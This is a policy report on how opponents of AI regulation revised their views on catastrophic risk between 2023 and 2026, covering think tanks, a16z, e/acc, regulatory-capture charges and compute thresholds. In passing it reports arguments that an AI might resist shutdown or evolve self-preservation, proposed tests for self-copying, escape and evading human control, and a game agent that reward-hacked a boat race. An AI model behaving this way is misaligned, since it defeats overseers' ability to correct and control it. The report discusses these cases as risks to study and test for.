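# How opponents of AI regulation changed their positions on catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

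## Who the light-touch advocates are and what they believed

Since 2023, American policymakers have argued over whether companies that build the most capable AI systems should owe the public any duties before releasing them. One camp holds that courts and agencies can deal with most AI harms under existing law after the harm occurs, and that earlier rules would cost more than they save. Its members usually call this a "light-touch" approach, so this report calls them light-touch advocates. In 2023 most of them dismissed warnings that AI might lead to human extinction. By the end of 2026 some had come to support government testing of models for dangerous abilities, chiefly help with weapons and cyberattacks. Others had barely changed their positions. Ten days after the November midterm elections, Londoño (2026) still made the light-touch case for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has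 a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, and noted that any heavier bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

### Four overlapping groups

The oldest arguments come from free-market think tanks: the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), TechFreedom and the much younger Abundance Institute. These institutes share people as well as ideas. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, previously worked at Cato and Mercatus. His running list of his own AI writing includes an AEI essay against a pause in AI development (April 2023), a TechFreedom podcast (June 2023) and coalition letters from 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which he co-wrote for the Abundance Institute, classed the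 AI fears of 2023 and 2024 as a "technopanic", an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. Because of this overlap, agreement among the six institutes in those years is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it looks.

Venture investors have a more practical complaint. The Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) speaks for start-ups, which it calls Little Tech, and *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) named bad government policy as the number one threat to them. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) pointed out that some start-ups have no lawyer, so a reporting duty that a large company can absorb may put a small one at a real disadvantage. Both a16z and Y Combinator, which funds companies at an even earlier stage, make money when young AI companies grow. But a16z argues in *A Roadmap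 for Federal AI Legislation* that because its funds run for 10 to 20 years, it has reason to want products that people can trust.

The accelerationists are more loosely organized, with no membership list or policy staff. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, formed online in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous posters, who held that technological progress is good in itself and that society should speed it up. Its best-known voice, "Beff Jezos", was identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with an AI hardware start-up. The movement reached a wider audience largely through investors such as Marc Andreessen and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, who both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

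Other light-touch advocates are officials and legislators, who can turn their views into orders or bills. David Sacks, a venture investor, was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September 2026, Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies and that the companies should stop asking for an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

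### Permissionless innovation

These groups share a default that Thierer (2014) stated in *Permissionless Innovation*: "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance carries the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, the inventor must first show that the product will do no harm. Both rules may eventually allow the same product, but Thierer's allows it while nobody knows whether it is harmful and the precautionary principle blocks it during that time, which can be long for a new technology.

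Thierer argues first that restrictions have costs nobody sees. Until around 1990 the internet was closed to commerce, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send e-mail for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner. No one could have listed the businesses the ban was holding back, because they appeared only after it ended. Thierer also argues that people learn what is dangerous by trying things and sometimes failing, so rules that stop them from trying also delay the discovery of safer methods. His third argument is that past fears have often proved wrong. In 2006, during a scare about predators on MySpace, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted for a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries. The Senate never passed it, and researchers who studied the danger found that it bore little relation to the scare.

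Light-touch advocates usually prefer to correct harms after they happen. Thierer would try education, transparency and other soft measures first, and would then generally prefer ex post remedies (liability and enforcement after harm) to ex ante controls (duties imposed before a product's release). In a later Mercatus brief, *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It*, Thierer (2022) counted courts, property rights and contracts among the institutions that innovation depends on. The investors make the same point by separating use from development. Ramaswamy and colleagues observed that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* extends this to damages and penalties, arguing that founders will be less likely to build a general-purpose tool if they face crippling fines or jail for what others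 do with it.

Ex post law also affects companies before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its product. This requires a victim who can sue, a cause that a court can trace and a defendant who can pay. Cases of fraud or discriminatory hiring tools will often meet those conditions. But an engineered pandemic could produce claims many times larger than any company's assets, and no courts would exist after human extinction.

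### Why irreversible harm is the hard case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the objection in one line in 2002: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quotes the line and takes it seriously, while adding that it does not make precaution the right default either. (Bostrom, Thierer notes, regards a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and would slow the dangerous inventions while speeding up the protective ones.)

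Thierer had never treated permissionless innovation as absolute. The 2014 book says that American law has sometimes acted in advance against extreme and direct physical dangers, but calls such cases extremely rare. In an undated profile, R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* reports a shorter version of this test, without probability or tangibility, and gives drones flying just above airport runways as a possible example. The 2023 study says that "killer robots", such as autonomous weapons built for assassination, may need some precautionary regulation.

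Human extinction would clearly be irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute over AI is about the test's other three terms, especially "highly probable." A one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction would fail the test, yet with eight billion people alive the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. A light-touch advocate can reply that the one in a hundred is a guess, and that officials who plan around the worst imaginable case would have forbidden many useful inventions. Thierer argues that the remedy could also be dangerous, because worldwide control of AI research might require mass surveillance or provoke hostility between nations. These replies show that such arithmetic cannot settle policy without better evidence for the probability, but they do not show that the risk is small.

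Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before it starts to prepare will probably be too late, because expertise and legal powers take years to build. They reject both pure reliance on the market and the precautionary principle. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate now, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and tests of models before release, and to hold off on heavier restrictions until the need is clear. Testing produces the evidence that defenders of permissionless innovation ask for before they will accept a restriction, so they can probably accept it more easily than other ex ante rules.

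### The vocabulary of the dispute

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and extinction risk is its extreme case. Extinction risk became a public policy issue in 2023 with a one-sentence statement whose signatories wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to rank as a global priority with pandemics and nuclear war. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* reproduces the statement in full. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to both weapons and the knowledge needed to make them.

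Licensing forbids the release of a model until a government body approves it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would do this for advanced models. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The two often come up together because a company may accept a federal rule more readily if it removes fifty possible state ones. Hashim and colleagues note, however, that neither Schiff's bill nor the two rival bills before Congress would preempt stronger state laws.

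A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition moves every few months, which is awkward for anyone drafting a statute, and lawmakers have therefore looked for something they can count. The usual choice is a compute threshold: a rule applies to a model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation gives the total:

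training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), plus about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

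6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 American executive order. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because it doesn't affect most small companies. But it measures effort and is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Thierer, who calls the attempt to limit computing power a "war on computation", objects in the R Street interview that a more powerful system is not necessarily more dangerous.

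### How to tell whether a position has changed

"Supports AI regulation" is too broad a label to show most of the changes in position between 2023 and 2026. Four questions show more of them: whether a person thinks the risk is real; who they think should act (the companies, the courts, the states or the federal government); which instrument they favor, from liability and disclosure through testing to licensing; and whether they want it to be voluntary or binding.

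An advocate's answer to one of these questions is a weaker guide to the others than one might expect. When Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 that they were free not to build superintelligence, he was saying that the companies should act by their own choice, and he was rejecting one instrument, government approval. At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. An administration can therefore adopt the language of safety without changing its answer to the fourth question.

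In March 2025, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz told the White House to regulate harms rather than model development, and warned against requirements based on "speculative fear". Their published summary proposes no government testing for catastrophic risks. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that the firm released a roadmap for Congress in December 2025, the week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In the roadmap, the firm suggested, as "one option", that a federal office test models for CBRN capabilities and for the ability to evade human control.

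The firm had thus changed its position on which policy instrument to use. It had shifted less on whether the risk is real. It wanted the office to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and it maintained that AI adds no net risk in cyberspace because attackers and defenders both gain. As in March, it thought the federal government should be responsible for model development and the states for harmful uses within their borders. It did not propose that a bad test result should block a release, or say whether developers would have to submit their models for testing. It did invite Congress to consider mandatory disclosure for the more powerful base models, covering such things as release date, intended uses and supported languages.

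## The case against extinction warnings in 2023

In 2023, light-touch advocates wrote about extinction mostly in reply to two short texts. The earlier was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. By May 5 it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

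The signatories cited as precedents society's restraint over human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, but they wanted labs to develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the reverse of permissionless innovation.

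On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement proposes no policy. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), describes its purpose as opening up discussion of the most severe risks. A critic could therefore accept the statement and still reject the pause, and many arguments against a pause are not about whether the risk is real.

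### Software without a will

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the a16z website on June 6, a week after the statement. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. His main argument is that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a "category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

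Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and again in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. In his view, evolution gave that drive to some social animals, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Unlike Andreessen, LeCun expected advanced AI to have goals, and he wanted designers to specify them explicitly, including safety limits.

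Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had already answered the toaster argument in April 2023, in a passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reprint as an example of extreme rhetoric. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably drive humanity extinct "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours", not because it had become evil or conscious. A chess program will take your queen without wanting to win in any human sense, and a system that plans toward some objective might likewise resist being switched off because it can't finish the task once it is off. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also disputed the point about evolution, arguing that competition among AI systems could select for self-preservation without anyone designing it.

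These replies seem to me too strong for Andreessen's version.

LeCun's argument is harder to dismiss, because it depends on whether engineers can specify objectives precisely and make the safety limits hold, and in 2023 nobody had shown whether they could.

The warnings also covered people misusing AI, not only machines with goals of their own. Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks's list of dangers included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Of the five common fears about AI that Andreessen discusses in the a16z essay, misuse is the only one he shares. He has "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would rely on existing criminal law, which already prohibits making a bioweapon, and use AI for cyberdefense and biological defense. He would also ban any harmful use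 found to be still legal. But prosecution comes after an attack and does little to deter an attacker who is willing to die, and defenders with the same AI tools may still need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

Andreessen also called the extinction thesis unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asked, and how would anyone know that a danger zone was near? (He questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings too, but a person with a motive to exaggerate can still be right.)

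Researchers cannot run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test parts of the thesis, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or deceives its evaluators. Failing such a test would be evidence of danger, though passing would not prove that later models were safe. Andreessen's question about the danger zone is therefore a fairly good argument for testing, which he did not propose in the essay. His own forecast that AI will never develop motives is no easier to falsify than the extinction forecast he attacked.

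LeCun opposed rules on AI research and development, and preferred to regulate products. In a *Financial Times* interview in October 2023, he called the debate over extinction risk premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. But a system could learn far less efficiently than an animal and still know enough chemistry or computer security to be dangerous. Waiting for such a design would also leave little time to prepare if it arrived suddenly.

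### The cost of delay

Andreessen (2023) reversed the moral argument for slowing AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder". His examples of preventable deaths include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. The manifesto lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes, and he blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale.

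In Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, AEI writer James Pethokoukis introduced the interview by saying that he had yet to find a word in Andreessen's manifesto to disagree with. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the manifesto's argument about lives would have been powerful on its own, but that its list of enemies undercut it.

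The argument is a serious one, and some rough numbers help to show what it depends on. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all of those deaths, and that a six-month pause would delay this by the full six months. The pause would cost 600,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, with eight billion people alive, it would have to reduce the probability of extinction by:

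600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075, or about 1 in 13,000

If the delay led to ten times as many deaths, the figure would be about 1 in 1,300. So somebody who thinks a pause would make extinction even slightly less likely could accept a large loss from delayed benefits, but somebody who thinks it would have no effect should accept none. These probabilities are guesses, but Andreessen's claim about lives also depends on a guess about what AI will do and when. The pause letter would not have affected most driving software or medical AI, since it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

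In June 2023, the venture firm Point Nine, which invests in AI start-ups, agreed completely with Andreessen's list of AI's benefits but disputed the rest of his essay in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*.

### Effective accelerationism

Fortune (2023) called the manifesto "effective-accelerationist", with good reason. Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development. His list of "patron saints" begins with two e/acc accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

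Those two had set out the doctrine in a July 2022 post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that physics favors systems that are better at capturing and using free energy, and that life, markets and intelligence are all products of this tendency. They conclude that civilization should further the tendency by growing and using more energy. They add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

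E/acc's indifference to biology makes it a poor answer to the extinction warnings. If machines replaced humanity and built a larger civilization, the doctrine would give no clear reason to regret it. Its step from physics to ethics is also weak, since a wildfire releases energy very effectively and nobody has a duty to spread one. Andreessen adopted the enthusiasm for energy and growth but not the indifference to biology. In the manifesto he insists that the machine of technology and markets "is not anti-human" and that people will remain the masters of technology. But people who warned of losing control doubted exactly that, and he offers little argument for it.

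### China

Andreessen ends the June essay with what he calls "the single greatest risk of AI", which is that China wins global dominance in it. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool of population control and intends to export it, so the United States should develop and adopt AI as fast as it can. The argument evidently worked on politicians. A July 2023 Fortune headline quoted Andreessen as saying that his policy conversations in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up.

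A pause by American companies alone could have let Chinese ones catch up. The signatories of the pause letter had anticipated this and asked that the pause include all key actors, but they had no way to get China to join. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did sign the letter, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* reports that leading AI scientists in China signed the May statement. So the worry was not purely Western, but the signatures don't show what the Chinese government would have agreed to.

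The argument is much weaker against other policies. The United States can test American models for weapons knowledge whether or not China does the same, and a test that takes weeks shrinks its lead far less than a six-month halt. Winning the race would also do the winner little good if it could not control what it had built. Andreessen's premises are also hard to reconcile. He argues that a ban is hopeless because AI is "like air" and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. If nothing else limited who could build it, no country could hope to dominate it for long.

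### Thierer's study of global controls

In his R Street study of June 2023, Thierer made the more detailed case against a pause. He asked how practical global controls on AI would be and whether they might create bigger existential risks. He then examined five controls Nick Bostrom had proposed for dangerous technologies: stopping the spread of dangerous information, restricting access to materials, deterring wrongdoers, assessing risks more carefully, and setting up surveillance that could stop destructive acts.

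Thierer thinks a pause would be futile because governments were spending heavily to advance AI. American agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in fiscal 2022, 13 percent more than the year before, and in March 2023 Britain announced £900 million for computing, including a new supercomputer. He doubts that treaties would hold, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a massive biological weapons program. Nuclear arsenals did shrink, from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but he says nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to agreements and how much to the cost of the weapons. He adds that material costs would not limit software in the same way.

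The claim about costs is the weakest part of the study. Thierer writes that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, citing a 2016 article. That was true of much research, but not of the training runs that the pause letter covered. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which would take a home graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second about 12,000 years. Training at that scale requires large data centers, which governments can find. His point holds better for models that are already trained, because anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on.

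The Soviet example also supports a narrower conclusion than Thierer's. He notes that the 1972 convention lacked any real enforcement mechanism, so its failure is as much a reason to insist on verification as to distrust treaties.

Thierer calls a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work", but he accepts that international accords can help against some malicious uses of AI. He suggests that the Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons and the nuclear non-proliferation regime might serve as models for limiting the trade in killer robots, and he sees some merit in Bostrom's proposals on materials, deterrence and risk assessment. For most other dangers, he recommends constant communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies, backed by "soft law" (informal rules, norms and agreements). He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities.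 He takes the subject more seriously than Andreessen, who published in the same month and opposed the same pause but attributed the warnings to an apocalypse cult.

### The technopanic thesis

Eleven months later, in the primer *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues tried to explain why the warnings had spread. They traced the turning point to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The open letters followed, and by June *Time* had a cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argued that news outlets competed to make the most outlandish claims, and that the resulting fear could push policymakers into rules that would stifle useful inventions.

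The paper's evidence is a collection of headlines and opinion pieces, some of them extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and Michael Cuenco of *American Affairs* called for an indefinite ban on AI. The paper is probably right that such proposals received more attention than their practicality deserved. But hand-picked examples can't show how common this kind of writing was, or whether it changed any policy.

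The primer defines a technopanic by the intensity of the response, so an intense response to a real danger would also count. The signs it lists include apocalyptic language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation and neglect of trade-offs. A true warning of catastrophe could easily display most of them. The primer lists Tegmark's argument about competence among the same examples as Cuenco's ban, but Tegmark's argument is a claim about how machines might behave and needs an answer on those terms. The primer does acknowledge that AI "can pose real threats" and that many critics have been levelheaded. Its thesis is therefore best read as an account of how people talked about the risk, which leaves open how large the risk was.

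### Positions on the four questions

The table scores the main authors on the four questions from the previous section. It separates loss of control from misuse because several authors answered differently on each. The primer mostly matches Thierer's row on the first question. It concedes real threats but treats claims of extinction as grandiose.

| | Is the risk real? | Who should act? | Which instrument? | Voluntary or binding? |
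|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen (June and October 2023) | Loss of control: no. Misuse: yes | Companies, police and defense agencies | Criminal law and defensive AI | Binding on people who misuse AI; no new duties for developers |
| e/acc founders (July 2022) | No reason to slow down | Builders and markets | None | Neither |
| LeCun (2023) | Loss of control: premature to debate | Engineers, with governments regulating products | Safety limits in the design; product rules | Binding for products, not for research |
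| Thierer (June 2023) | Autonomous weapons: yes. Superintelligence: uncertain | Governments, developers and professional bodies together | Communication, soft law and some weapons accords | Mostly voluntary, with possible binding rules for weapons |

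## The claim that risk warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

Many light-touch advocates also distrusted the warnings of 2023 because some of the people giving them ran AI companies. The advocates suspected regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In their account, a leading company warns that AI is dangerous, and the government responds with licenses or other duties that cost every company about the same. Start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run and modify, cannot afford to comply, so the leader keeps its market without having to make a better product.

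The scheme depends mostly on fixed costs. If compliance costs $2 million a year for lawyers, testers and auditors, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. Waiting for a license can also hurt a start-up, which has to keep paying its staff and may run out of money before it gets an answer.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

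The idea behind the charge is much older than the AI debate. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. To his surprise, companies did not always oppose costly rules for their own industries, and a few feared he would get rid of the rules. He concluded that businesses and workers want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

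Yandle named his theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers do because they sell more when the legal sellers are shut. His oldest example is the weavers of London, who obtained a clause in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to be the London width.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass. It doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the Baptists are lying, since Sunday drinking may do real harm even if bootleggers profit from the ban. Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

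Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists were the people spreading a moral panic, and his bootleggers were those who took advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He repeated the comparison a month later on a podcast sponsored by his firm, according to Fortune (2023). By bootleggers he meant the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He wanted large companies to build AI as aggressively as they liked, but not to form a cartel "insulated from market competition", as The Decoder quoted him.

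### From the Senate hearing to the "DMV for AI"

Three weeks before that essay, at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman made proposals that were an obvious target for Andreessen. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license any project beyond a set level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

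People who wanted AI rules were worrying about capture before Andreessen wrote about it. Altman himself raised the danger to competition when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favored licensing, then named regulatory capture as a risk. He feared an agency that only appeared to act, while its paperwork kept out "the little players". Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead.

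Altman's written testimony gives some support to the suspicion of regulatory capture. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it offered its best models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse. A law requiring both practices would have changed little for OpenAI. An open-source developer could test its models but not monitor their use, because other people run the copies.

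In late October 2023, two prominent AI researchers made the charge more bluntly. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, were attempting regulatory capture, and that a few companies would control AI if the campaign of fear succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

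Two years later the charge came from the White House. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published on October 13, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. The next day David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

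The speech is weak evidence that risk warnings are a bid for regulatory capture. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he did not ask for licenses. A suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", but he proposed having policy ideas and a system of disclosure ready for that crisis.

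Sacks had a stronger case with SB 53, a California transparency law for large AI developers that Anthropic had supported. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sells to tens of thousands of them. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side.

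Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, after leaving the czar's post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the dispute began when the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then compared a federal AI agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. He wrote of frontier AI that "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

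By September others had joined Sacks, including some with no obvious reason to. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could produce an oligopoly. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

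Some of the September critics worried about an agreement between companies rather than a license. AI leaders had begun to suggest coordinating to slow AI down, and companies that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) ran under a quoted demand that AI leaders stop pretending antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". The worry is reasonable because cartels do restrict output, but companies outside such an agreement could use the time to catch up. The leaders would therefore profit from it only if the government also bound their rivals.

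### Three versions of the charge

Some people who make the capture charge mean that the executives don't believe their own warnings. Ng and Sacks came closest to saying this when they spoke of companies "creating" fear and of "fear-mongering". One could test the claim by checking what the executives said before they had anything to sell, and whether people with nothing to sell agree with them.

Others accept that many of the warnings are honest but expect companies to exploit them. This is Yandle's theory, and *The Precautionary Empire*, by a16z's Collin McCune (2025), repeats it almost unchanged, saying that idealists think they are protecting the public while opportunists know they are protecting market share. Evidence of exploitation would come from the text of the bills and from whether it shifts toward the leading companies' interests as they lobby.

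The entrenchment charge, which is roughly Lonsdale's, is that the rules would favor large companies regardless of the motives behind them. The relevant evidence is what compliance costs and how many new companies enter an industry after similar rules take effect. Of the three charges, only this one is by itself a reason to vote against a bill, because a company's honesty or self-interest doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good or would ruin its competitors.

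### Whether the executives mean it

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman had written it on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and his co-founders announced OpenAI. Clark gave a similar example in his speech. In December 2016, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit without a commercial product, he and Amodei published a post about a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It had instead learned to drive in circles and set its boat on fire, because that scored more points than finishing. Amodei said that the boat "explains the safety problem".

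Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds the views of outsiders. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer such a survey, and academics can be wrong about a subject without being paid to be. But the result is hard to square with the idea that companies invented the fear. (It doesn't prove that any particular executive shares it.)

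The best evidence against this claim is Altman's own record. In May 2025 he told the Senate that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again. Altman may tell each government what it wants to hear, or he may ask for what he thinks he can get, but his record doesn't look like a steady campaign for a protective license. He stopped asking for one in 2025, when OpenAI was much larger than in 2023 and had more to protect.

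As a general explanation of the warnings, then, the insincerity charge is probably false.

### What lobbying did to the rules

The public positions of most leading companies give little support to the claim that they wanted binding rules to protect themselves. IBM's witness at the 2023 hearing said that no new agency was needed. In November 2024 Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, and a16z said in a joint statement that regulation should come "only if its benefits outweigh its costs", including the burden on start-ups. According to AI News, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor in August 2025 to oppose rules that might drive start-ups out of the state. Several large developers had also opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support its successor, SB 53.

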